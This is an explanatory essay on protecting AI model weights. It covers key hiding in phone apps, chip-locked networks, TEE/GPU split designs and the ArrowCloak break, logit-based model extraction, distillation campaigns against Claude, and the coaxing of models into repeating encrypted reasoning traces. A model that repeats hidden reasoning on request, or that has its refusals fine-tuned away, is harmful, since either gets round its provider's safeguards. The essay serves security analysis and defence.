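Developers can make extracting the key more laborious. They can scatter the key through the program in pieces, but the program has to assemble them before it can use the key, and the owner can wait for that moment. They can keep the key on a server and send it only to apps with a valid licence, but a paying customer has one, so the key still ends up in their phone's memory. They can also have the app check for debugging tools and close if it finds any, but this check relies on the operating system,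 and an owner who controls the operating system can change the result.

Such tricks may delay an attacker by days or weeks, which can be worthwhile for a model that its developer replaces every month but is much less useful for one that stays valuable for years. The attacker also has to succeed on only one phone, because every customer's copy contains the same weights.

Most modern phones have a secure area, a kind of TEE, that can hold a key and never release it. This doesn't protect the model if the secure area decrypts the weights and passes them to an ordinary app. The model has to run in the secure area too, which was hard in 2020 because programs there could not easily use the phone's GPU. Of the apps that Sun and colleagues studied, 54% used the GPU to run faster.

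### Keys built into the network

A developer can instead leave the file readable and make the network depend on a secret. In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) put the secret in the chip that runs the network.

A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. For weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 1, the sum is 5. The neuron then often applies a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. In the locked network, a secret key bit decides whether the chip flips the sign of the sum before this step. If the bit is 0, the neuron outputs 5, but if it is 1, the sum becomes −5 and the neuron outputs 0. The developer trains the network with the flips in place, so the weights are right only for that key. On an ordinary chip, which never flips a sign, about half the neurons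 give wrong outputs, and each layer passes its errors to the next.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 73.22 to 80.17% without the key, depending on the network and the data. If these are percentage points, a network that was 90% accurate with the key would be only 10 to 17% accurate without it.

They also report that the lock withstood fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains the published network on his own data. A fair test compares the retrained network with a new one that the attacker trains from scratch on the same data. The lock has worked if starting from the locked weights gives him no advantage. A lock that holds when the attacker has little data may still fail when he has more, though an attacker with enough data and computing power would have little need for the locked model.

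Learning the key is a more complete attack than retraining, because the attacker can then remove the lock for good. Flipping the sign of a sum is the same as flipping the sign of every weight in it:

−(2 × 3 − 1 × 1) = (−2) × 3 + 1 × 1 = −5

Someone who knows which neurons have a key bit of 1 can flip the signs of those neurons' weights and save the result as an ordinary network that runs on any chip. The developer publishes one file trained for one key, so every approved chip that runs it must use that key, and extracting the key from a single chip unlocks the model for everyone.

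An attacker may not even have to open a chip. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) describes an attack on a different lock, whose key comes from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into bits unique to each chip. Each key bit determines whether certain columns in the network's table of weights are swapped. The attackers guessed one bit at a time. They tried both values, measured how accurately the network classified many examples, and kept the value that gave the higher accuracy.

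For a 128-bit key, the attack takes 2 × 128 = 256 measurements instead of 2^128 guesses. In tests on 100 encrypted versions of a network, it recovered 85% of the key in a couple of minutes. An AES key must be exactly right to work, but this partly correct key produced a model that was up to 93% accurate, compared with 96% for the original.

The attackers did not try their attack on the chip-locked network of Chakraborty and colleagues. But its key also consists of separate bits with separate effects, so a developer should test the network against that attack before trusting it.

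AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, lock the input to an image classifier. They divide each image into blocks, shuffle the pixels in each block in a secret order, and train the network on the shuffled images. Accuracy is close to normal with the right order and falls steeply with a wrong one. This needs no special chip, but some program on the customer's device has to shuffle each new image. If that program runs in ordinary memory, the customer can recover the secret order by giving it an image in which every pixel is different and seeing where each one ends up.

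### Dividing the work with an ordinary GPU

Many devices combine a TEE that is too slow to run a language model alone with a fast GPU whose memory the owner can read. In a split design, the secrets stay in the TEE and the GPU does most of the multiplication.

Slalom, published by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh in 2019, was the first well-known system of this kind. It hides the user's input from the GPU. For example, if the weight is 3 and the secret input is 4, the TEE adds a random number, say 10, to the input and sends 14 to the GPU, which returns 3 × 14 = 42. The TEE worked out 3 × 10 = 30 beforehand, so it subtracts 30 and gets 12. It also checks the GPU's calculation. But the GPU needs the unencrypted weight to do the multiplication, so Slalom doesn't keep the weights secret.

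Later designs try to hide the weights as well. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of these designs that includes TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard, two systems for running language models on customers' devices. The TEE puts the rows of a weight table in a secret order and multiplies each row by a secret number before giving the table to the GPU. The GPU multiplies the input by the scrambled table, and the TEE puts the results back in order and divides out the secret numbers.

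The scrambling has to be simple because the TEE must undo it for every input. For a table with 4,096 rows of 4,096 weights, the GPU does about 16.8 million multiplications per token and the TEE only 4,096 divisions. A more thorough scrambling could easily take the TEE as much work to undo as doing the multiplication without the GPU.

### Matching scrambled rows to a public model

Reordering and rescaling don't change the direction in which each row points. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model on private data, which changes the weights slightly. One of the model's tables has three rows of two weights each.

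| Row | Public model | Private model | Secret multiplier | Secret position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | (4.1, 1.0) | 2 | second |
| B | (1, 3) | (1.0, 3.2) | 0.5 | third |
| C | (−2, 2) | (−2.1, 1.9) | 3 | first |

The GPU receives (−6.3, 5.7), (8.2, 2.0) and (0.5, 1.6). For the input (1, 1), it returns −0.6, 10.2 and 2.1. The TEE divides these by 3, 2 and 0.5 and restores their original order. The results, 5.1, 4.2 and −0.2, are the private model's correct outputs.

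The device's owner can read the three scrambled rows and download the public model. He draws each row as an arrow from the origin and measures its angle from the horizontal axis. The scrambled rows point at 137.9°, 13.7° and 72.6°. The public rows A, B and C point at 14.0°, 71.6° and 135.0°. So the first scrambled row must be C, the second A and the third B.

He then estimates the multipliers by comparing lengths. The second scrambled row is 8.44 long and public row A is 4.12 long, so the multiplier is about 2.05, close to the true value of 2. Dividing the scrambled row by 2.05 gives (4.0, 0.98), while the actual private row is (4.1, 1.0). The rebuilt row has exactly the direction that the company's private training produced.

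Matching is easier in a real network than in this example. Each row has hundreds or thousands of weights, and two unrelated rows of that length are almost always close to perpendicular, so the correct match stands out.

According to Liu and colleagues, *Game of Arrows* (2025) showed that five widely used designs preserve directions in this way. Its attack, ArrowMatch, uses the directions to find the order of the rows, then corrects the rows' lengths by querying the protected model and fitting the copy to its outputs.

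### ArrowCloak and how it broke

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a repair called ArrowCloak, which turns each row away from its original direction. The TEE makes a secret row v by adding up the private rows in random proportions. It then replaces each private row wᵢ with

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that vary from row to row, and shuffles the results. The TEE can still correct the GPU's answers cheaply. It multiplies the input by v once and subtracts the right multiple of that number from each answer. The scrambled rows now look almost as different from the public ones as random rows would, so ArrowMatch fails.

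Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in August 2026, using the fact that every masked row contains a multiple of the same vector v. For example, if each row had three weights and v were (0, 0, 10), the mask would change only the third weight. An attacker could drop that weight from every row of both the masked and public models, then match rows by the direction of their remaining weights.

The real v is spread over all the weights in a row, but the attacker can recover its direction with singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the direction in which a set of rows varies most. The mask is so much stronger than the remaining variation that this direction is almost exactly that of v. Across the protected layers of three models, the estimate was never more than 0.032 degrees off.

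The attacker removes this direction from both sets of rows and finds the best one-to-one matching between the two sets. For each matched pair, he estimates pᵢ and the amount of mask in the row, then uses these estimates to undo the scrambling. He needs the scrambled weights and the public model, but no answers from the protected model and no private data.

Liu and colleagues ran the attack against the released ArrowCloak software with its original settings. They tested an image classifier (ViT-B/16) and two language models (BERT-base and GPT-2) trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

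| Model | Rows matched correctly | Accuracy of the private model | Accuracy of the rebuilt model | Same answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

The attack on BERT-base took 11.5 seconds on a machine with one GPU. A rebuilt model for outlining objects in medical images agreed with the original on 98.35% of its output. Two rebuilt image generators matched the originals less closely. In the examples shown for one of them, the main subjects were the same but the details differed.

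All of these models are small, and none is a modern chatbot. But the researchers' analysis predicts that v becomes easier to find as the tables get wider, so size alone probably wouldn't protect a larger model.

The attack depends on the public model. When Liu and colleagues used a GPT-2 that someone else had trained independently, they matched only 0.09% of the rows, and the rebuilt model was right 51.83% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. A developer that trained its model from scratch and never published any version of it would be safe from this attack. That is some reassurance for the largest laboratories, but an attacker with another clue might still undo the scrambling. Many smaller companies build on public models, as Mistral did for its model that leaked, and an attacker who doesn't know which public model they used can test the likely ones. On the researchers' test for a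 match, the correct GPT-2 scored 0.80 and the unrelated one 0.009.

### A borrowed proof

ArrowCloak's designers had argued mathematically that it was secure. They wrote the relation between the public and scrambled weights as a set of equations with small errors, and concluded that recovering the weights was a hard problem of the same kind that protects ML-KEM.

Liu and colleagues object that this argument goes in the wrong direction. To show that ArrowCloak is as secure as the equations are hard to solve, the designers had to prove that anyone who could unscramble ArrowCloak could also solve the equations. Writing ArrowCloak in the form of the equations doesn't prove this, because easy problems can be written that way too. For example, 2x = 6 can be written as an equation with an error of zero.

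The fit with the hard version of the problem was also imperfect, because that version needs random coefficients and independent errors, and here both came from the same private weights. The designers had tested whether the differences between the public and private weights followed a bell curve, as the errors should. In several of the real models, they mostly did not. Liu and colleagues then built a model whose differences did follow a bell curve, and still matched 99.9% of its rows.

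A separate group, Chiang and colleagues, had criticised the same proof a few weeks earlier in a paper on a system called MOSAIC, but they did not recover a model. A buyer should be wary of a scrambled model whose makers say it is "based on" a hard problem, unless cryptographers have checked the proof.

### The price of a stronger mask

Using many secret rows instead of one is an obvious improvement, because the attacker then has to remove more of each weight row along with the mask. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, whose rows have 768 weights. The last column compares the arithmetic the TEE does to correct the GPU's answers with the arithmetic it would do to run the protected layers itself.

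| Secret rows | Rows matched correctly | Same answer as the private model | Work left for the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

There are only two possible answers in this task, so 48% agreement is no better than chance. With 512 secret rows, the mask defeats the attack, but the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. These are operation counts rather than measured times, so a real device might do somewhat better or worse. The attacker also found the order of the rows in every case, which a better attack might exploit.

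### Keeping only the private part in the TEE

Other split designs save work by protecting some layers and leaving the rest unscrambled. *eNNclave* (Schlögl and Böhme, 2020) presents a tool that cuts a network at any layer and puts the layers on one side in a TEE. The resulting networks were nearly as accurate as networks in which every layer contained private information, which suggests that the exposed layers can often be generic.

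Exposing layers that contain private information is dangerous. Zhang, Gong and colleagues argued in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024) that an attacker can take the exposed layers, fill the gaps with layers from a similar public model, and train the combination on a modest number of answers from the protected model. They proposed deciding before training which parts to protect. The developer freezes a public model, trains only small added parts on private data, and keeps all of those parts in the TEE.

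*Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division on servers. Each supplier of specialist knowledge, such as a law firm, trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a larger model. The adapter runs in a TEE on the processor, while the larger model runs on an ordinary GPU. In tests with GPT-2 Large and a Llama model with one billion parameters, this was 8.1 to 11.9 times as fast as running everything in the TEE or using a simpler way of dividing the work. Accuracy matched that of ordinary fine-tuning.

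A design like this has to hide more than the adapter's weights. A common type of adapter multiplies its input by a fixed table of numbers, so a GPU owner who sees enough inputs and their unmasked outputs can work out the table, as a user can in some homomorphic encryption systems. To prevent this, the TEE has to do enough of the surrounding calculation that the GPU never handles both an input and its unmasked output.

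This approach also leaves the main model exposed by design, so a laboratory whose whole model is secret can't use it. It suits a company that has added something valuable to a public model.

### Decrypting the whole model in the secure area

The remaining option is to keep the whole model out of the owner's reach while it runs. TZ-LLM, a 2025 research system, does this with TrustZone, a security feature of the Arm processors used in most phones. TrustZone splits the processor into an ordinary side, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure side, whose memory the ordinary side cannot read. TZ-LLM stores the model encrypted and decrypts it only on the secure side. It avoids the matching attacks because the ordinary side never receives any weights to match, scrambled or not.

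The difficulty is speed, for reasons that a calculation can show. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, give the example of a 70-billion-parameter model that takes up 38 gigabytes at four bits per weight. The chip has to read all the weights for each token. Apple's M4 Max reads 400 gigabytes a second, so it can produce

400 ÷ 38 ≈ 10.5 tokens per second.

If the same device decrypts 5 gigabytes a second, decrypting the 38-gigabyte model takes 7.6 seconds. That delay is tolerable once, when the model starts, but decrypting the model again for every token would make it about 80 times slower. The secure area therefore has to keep the decrypted weights in its memory for the whole reply. On a phone, this leaves less memory for other apps, and if the phone frees that memory between questions, it has to decrypt the model again for the next one.

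TZ-LLM shortens the wait by decrypting later layers while the processor works on earlier ones, which is possible because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order. It also lets the secure side and ordinary apps take turns using the phone's AI accelerator, which removes the obstacle the app developers faced in 2020. Only a small part of the accelerator's control software has to run on the secure side, so there is less code in which a mistake could expose the weights.

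An owner might still read the decrypted weights by exploiting a flaw in the secure side's software or in the way it shares the accelerator. TrustZone blocks access to memory but does not encrypt it, so the owner could also try to read the memory chips directly. This is harder on a phone than on a server, because a phone's memory usually sits on top of the processor or is soldered next to it, whereas the attackers of data-centre TEEs could fit an interposer into the server's memory slot.

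The developer also has to trust every type of phone it allows to run the model. If it supports 200 types and one has a serious flaw, an attacker can buy that one. Limiting the model to recent phones with good security records would help, but it would also mean fewer customers.

### Licences for one device

Vinjam and Narukulla propose tying each copy of a model to one device. When a customer registers a computer, the developer's licensing server checks the computer's attestation, as a key broker does, and encrypts the model's key for that device only. If the customer copies the encrypted weights to a second computer, that computer can't decrypt the key, and copying the licence too doesn't help because it names the first device. OpenAI's 2024 proposal to encrypt weights for particular GPUs uses much the same idea.

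Such a licence would address a common problem. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies' apps using the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. A supplier of face-recognition models charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices, so copying one saved a lot of money. A device-bound key would make a copied licence useless. It might also have stopped the employee who leaked Mistral's model, if he could copy files but did not know how to extract weights from a running machine.

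The proposal is weaker against a determined owner. The secure hardware decrypts the key and then loads the weights "into the inference engine" without saving them to disk. On the computers that Vinjam and Narukulla describe, that engine runs on ordinary processors and GPUs, so the decrypted weights would be in memory that the owner can read, as they were in the phone apps. The proposal also accepts a TPM, a security chip found in most PCs, as the secure hardware. A TPM can store a key and sign reports, but it is far too limited to run a language model, so it has to release the key to the main processor. Vinjam has applied for patents on parts of the design. The paper presents it as a reference architecture and reports no tests of attacks on a working version.

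DeepAttest, an earlier system by Chen, Fu and colleagues, uses a trusted execution environment to make a device run only models that carry that device's own fingerprint in their weights. A manufacturer can use it to stop customers from loading pirated models onto its hardware, but someone could still take the weights and run them on a computer that doesn't check for a fingerprint.

A device-bound licence therefore needs something like TZ-LLM to keep the weights in the secure area after the key arrives. Otherwise a customer can register a computer, pay for the licence, and copy the decrypted weights the first time the model starts.

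## Does encryption stop copying or misuse through the model's answers?

Encryption doesn't stop people from copying a model through its answers, even if the secure area works perfectly and nobody ever reads the decrypted weights. Every answer depends on the weights, so someone who collects enough answers can calculate some of the weights exactly (model extraction) or train another model to answer in a similar way (distillation). Both methods use only what any paying customer receives.

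### Working out a layer from the scores

The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The length of the internal list is the model's width. Take a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens. Call the internal numbers h₁ and h₂, and suppose the secret last layer computes the four scores as

h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and 2h₁ − h₂

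An attacker sends three prompts. The internal numbers are (3, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 0), but he sees only the scores.

| Prompt | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The third row is twice the first minus the second. Each new row will be some combination of the first two, however many prompts he sends, because the model has only two internal numbers to vary. From this he can infer that the width is two.

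He also recovers most of the layer itself. Pairing the scores in the first two answers gives (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0), while the secret pairs are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The numbers differ, but in both sets the third pair is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. He still lacks the two-by-two table that converts one set into the other. More answers won't reveal it, because the rest of the model could produce the same scores with either set of internal numbers.

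Carlini, Paleka and colleagues applied this method to real models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Because of rounding, real scores are never exact combinations of earlier ones, so the researchers used singular value decomposition and looked for a sudden drop in how much each extra direction contributed. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the drop came at 2,047, one short of the true width of 2,048.

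Commercial services did not show customers all the scores. OpenAI's service gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's score, which was enough for an attacker to work out the rest. Suppose the attacker adds 100 to an unlikely token's score, which pushes it into the top five. If its log-probability is now 97 higher than that of the token that normally comes first, its real score must be 3 lower than that token's. The attacker can compare four tokens with the normal first token in each request and repeat this for the whole vocabulary.

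With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five models that the company was selling in January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

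OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same leak and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, for under $1,000.

OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested refusing requests that both use a bias and ask for log-probabilities. This makes the attack about ten times more expensive but does not stop it, because an attacker can adjust the biases until the model chooses a different token, and so recover the scores from the chosen tokens alone, using about 3.7 requests per score. Removing the bias option would stop the attack, but customers who use the option for legitimate purposes would lose it.

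The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or 131 million, just under 2% of the total. The earlier layers contain non-linear steps, so their outputs do not combine in this simple way, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the method to them.

### Recovering whole networks

Researchers can recover every layer of some very small networks by looking for kinks, where the slope of the output changes abruptly. Suppose a neuron outputs 2x − 6 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network multiplies the result by 5. As an attacker raises x, the output stays at 0 until x reaches 3, then climbs by 10 for every unit increase in x. The attacker can't tell whether the weights are 2 and 5 or 1 and 10, but this doesn't matter because both give the same answers. With many inputs, the kink lies along a surface whose tilt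 gives the ratios between the neuron's weights. The attacker must also find out on which side of the surface the neuron is active (the sign) before moving on to the next layer.

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2020 attack of this kind extracted a digit-recognising network with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries. Before the paper's own attack, others could rarely recover layers beyond the third. Another group reported extracting a network of 1.2 million parameters in 2024, but its experiments assumed that the attacker already knew the weights apart from their signs. The 2025 attack recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons each, from queries alone. On 73% of the input space, the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's. The attacker had to see the network's raw output,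 computed with 64-bit precision.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, copied networks using much less information. Their attack uses only the network's final label, such as "dog" or "cat", and traces the border between labels, which bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. They extracted trained networks 16 neurons wide with four or six hidden layers. On 100,000 random inputs, the copies gave the same label as the originals more than 98% of the time, though agreement on real pictures could be different.

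Network depth remains an obstacle to extraction. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that is almost always on can halt a label-only attack, because the attacker never sees it switch off. Observing that switch becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. The paper proposes recovering the missing weights from their effect on later layers instead, and Ito and colleagues use a technique of this kind.

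A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that the attacker has the weights, because very different weights can produce the same labels, as Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation*. Their reconstructions agreed with small artificial networks at least 98.9% of the time, but with two classifiers of ordinary photographs only 56 to 58%. Even the lower rates required access to internal values that a customer would not have.

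Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, seem to have come closest to copying the inside of a large language model. They took single blocks out of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, chose each block's numerical inputs and read its outputs. Their copies had a median error below 1% when the block computed with high precision and below 5% with the coarser arithmetic that real services use, though none of the copies made with coarser arithmetic matched every stored weight. A chatbot's customer can't choose a block's inputs or read its outputs, because many other layers stand between the customer's words and the block, and between the block and the reply. Shi and Fu say that getting the necessary numbers from a model's final output "remains unsolved".

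Exact extraction is currently a minor threat to large models. The threat could grow if a service returned more detailed output than it needs to, but services can easily avoid doing so.

### Training on the answers

Distillation trains a new model (the student) on the answers of an old one (the teacher). It produces only an approximate copy, but it works on models of any size because it requires only the teacher's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

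Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of training their own models on Claude's answers, in breach of the company's terms of service. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
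| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

This averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers that spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

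DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A student model can use such grades to learn from its own attempts by trial and error, instead of only imitating Claude's answers. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

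Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It has not published this evidence, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. In July Moonshot denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. That denial covers only one model and does not settle whether Moonshot queried Claude in the way Anthropic describes.

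In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, according to The Indian Express (*DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*).

Others defend distillation itself. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works" and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* American laboratories also face an obvious charge of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on other people's writing from the internet. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* concedes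 that any serious treatment of the subject has to answer that charge.

The US government has sided with the laboratories. Besides the warning from the NSA, FBI and CISA about six Chinese firms, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios both described distillation as "stealing" in late July. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that the administration was considering sanctions. The Just Security article, an opinion piece, describes how sanctions might work. The government would first restrict American exports to the three laboratories, then bar American cloud companies from renting them chips for training, and finally cut them off from the US financial system if they continued. Transformer argues that tighter chip controls would do more, because a distiller still needs chips to train the student model.

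### How much did the students learn?

Anthropic says these laboratories' recent progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic competes with them and supports export controls, so it has an interest in saying so. Just Security says it is hard to measure from outside how much the laboratories gained, and Transformer says nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' ingenuity.

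If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Developers train large models on trillions, so the exchanges can't have replaced most of the training. They could still matter a great deal in the last stages, when a developer uses much less data to teach a model to reason, write programs and use tools, which are the skills the laboratories asked about.

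A study from August 2026 looked for traces of distillation in the models themselves. Researchers in Tübingen and elsewhere gave open-weight models 90 questions, each with the first few words of a closed model's hidden reasoning about it. Kimi K3 often continued in words strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and an American one, Inkling, showed no such similarity to Claude. According to The Indian Express, the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 might, for example, have learned some of Claude's patterns from text that other people had generated and posted online. I would expect such text to affect the other models too, so the result is suspicious, but it is little evidence of how much any distillation improved Kimi K3.

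Anthropic announced in October that new measures had cut the data harvested in such attacks by 90 to 99%. That would make distillation slower and more expensive. But the figure measures the data taken rather than the capability gained from it, and a company can only count the harvesting it detects.

### The encrypted reasoning that models read aloud

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers usually hide these steps and show at most a summary, partly because raw reasoning, with its false starts and corrections, is better training material than a finished answer. To avoid storing the reasoning, a provider can encrypt it and send it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request.

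Researchers could read these blocks without breaking the cipher because the provider's servers decrypt them for the model, and a model can be persuaded to repeat what it has been given. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated 10 August 2026, they passed blocks from the strongest models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote out the contents. The flaw endangered customers as well as providers. The paper describes decoding 315,320 blocks that people had left in public places online, and finding 367 items of personal information and 182 passwords or other credentials.

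OpenAI says that a campaign to extract hidden reasoning began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot and shut the campaign down by 28 July. It did not say how many attempts succeeded. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot in September of saving Claude's encrypted reasoning and getting Claude to restore it in new conversations.

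OpenAI's first repair, in August, stopped customers from replaying reasoning into another model but did not cover compaction, a feature that compresses a long conversation into an encrypted item. The security company Xint found that it could hide GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning inside such an item and have the older GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o repeat it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that OpenAI fixed this on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint argued that the flaw made large-scale distillation possible, but did not report training a model to test this.

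The encryption kept customers from reading the blocks directly, but it didn't tie each block tightly enough to its intended context. A provider could include the account, conversation and model in the unencrypted data that an AES-GCM tag covers, and refuse to decrypt the block in any other context. That would prevent transfers between models, but customers could no longer keep the reasoning when they switched models mid-conversation.

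Encryption would not stop someone from coaxing the original model into repeating its own reasoning. To prevent that, the provider has to check the model's output and train it to refuse. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran this test itself, and outside attackers may find methods that the test didn't include.

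### Customers with a valid key

Someone who wants to misuse a model may not need to copy it. A licensed customer might, for example, ask it for help attacking a hospital's computers. He is using a genuine chip and the approved program, so the key broker releases the key. Encryption has worked as intended, and whether he gets help depends on the model's trained refusals, on filters, and on how carefully the owner chose its customers.

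Encryption can still protect these safeguards from tampering. As long as the weights stay sealed, neither a thief nor a customer can train the refusals away or edit them out. The owner can also put its filters in the same approved program as the model. If a customer deletes a filter, the program's measurement changes and the broker withholds the key.

This works only if the approved program does nothing except answer questions. Many businesses want to fine-tune a model on their own data, and a program that lets them do this inside the TEE may also let them train away its refusals without seeing the weights. The owner could have the program test each fine-tuned model and delete any that has become too compliant, but the tests can miss some.

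Distillation is another way around the safeguards, since a student model does not automatically inherit its teacher's. OpenAI notes that the danger exists even if the teacher answers no harmful questions. A student that learns from many harmless answers about programming and defending computers may learn skills that also work for attacking them, and its developer decides whether it refuses any requests.

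### Private questions and abuse monitoring

Providers catch much misuse by looking at what customers ask, and a TEE can stop them from looking. When a TEE is used to protect the user's data, Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare the result to an end-to-end encrypted channel between the user and the model. They recommend that users be able to verify that the program doesn't save, copy or log their questions, which both a hospital and someone planning an attack would want.

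Encrypting users' questions so that the provider cannot read them would make distillation campaigns harder to detect. In the campaigns Anthropic described, each question looked harmless, and the company noticed the pattern because variations of the same question arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. It could not have compared the wording of encrypted questions. Unless the service also hid who was asking, Anthropic could still have seen that accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at the same times, which exposed part of DeepSeek's campaign.

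Supporters of private AI can reply that a filter doesn't need a human reader. The provider can run it inside the enclave, where it checks the unencrypted question and answer and blocks dangerous ones without sending anything out. This seems right to me for a single question that is plainly dangerous, because the filter works the same way inside the enclave as outside it.

Filtering inside the enclave works less well when the filter is uncertain. Suppose customers ask ten million questions a day, ten of them from people planning something terrible. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly flags one harmless question in a thousand will flag nine dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. An ordinary provider can have staff or a slower model examine the flagged conversations and look at what else those customers have asked. If nobody outside the enclave may see the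 conversations, the program must either block all the flagged questions, which annoys about 10,000 innocent people a day, or let the doubtful ones through. A second, more careful model inside the enclave would reduce mistakes, but the provider couldn't easily check how many remained.

Patterns across accounts are even harder to detect. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would have missed the distillation campaigns. The enclaves could pool past questions and check them for repetition, but then the service would be keeping records of what people asked, even if only other enclaves could read them.

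The provider could let the filter send an alarm when it finds something serious, but users would want to know what triggers it. They can check that the code sends only a yes or no, but the filter is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights whether the provider has also trained it to report, say, trade unionists. Publishing the weights lets users test the filter on their own questions, but it also lets an attacker privately try different wordings until one gets through.

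When a model runs on a customer's own premises without a network connection, no alarm can reach the provider. The customer can keep rephrasing a forbidden question without losing his account. The program could lock itself after, for example, 20 blocked questions, if it has a counter that the customer can't reset.

I think filters in the enclave are good enough for a model whose worst answers are embarrassing or mildly harmful. For a model that could give real help with a biological weapon, the provider probably needs to be able to examine suspicious conversations. It can still offer partial privacy by publishing the exact conditions under which the program releases a conversation to reviewers, so users can decide whether to accept them.

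### A leak is permanent

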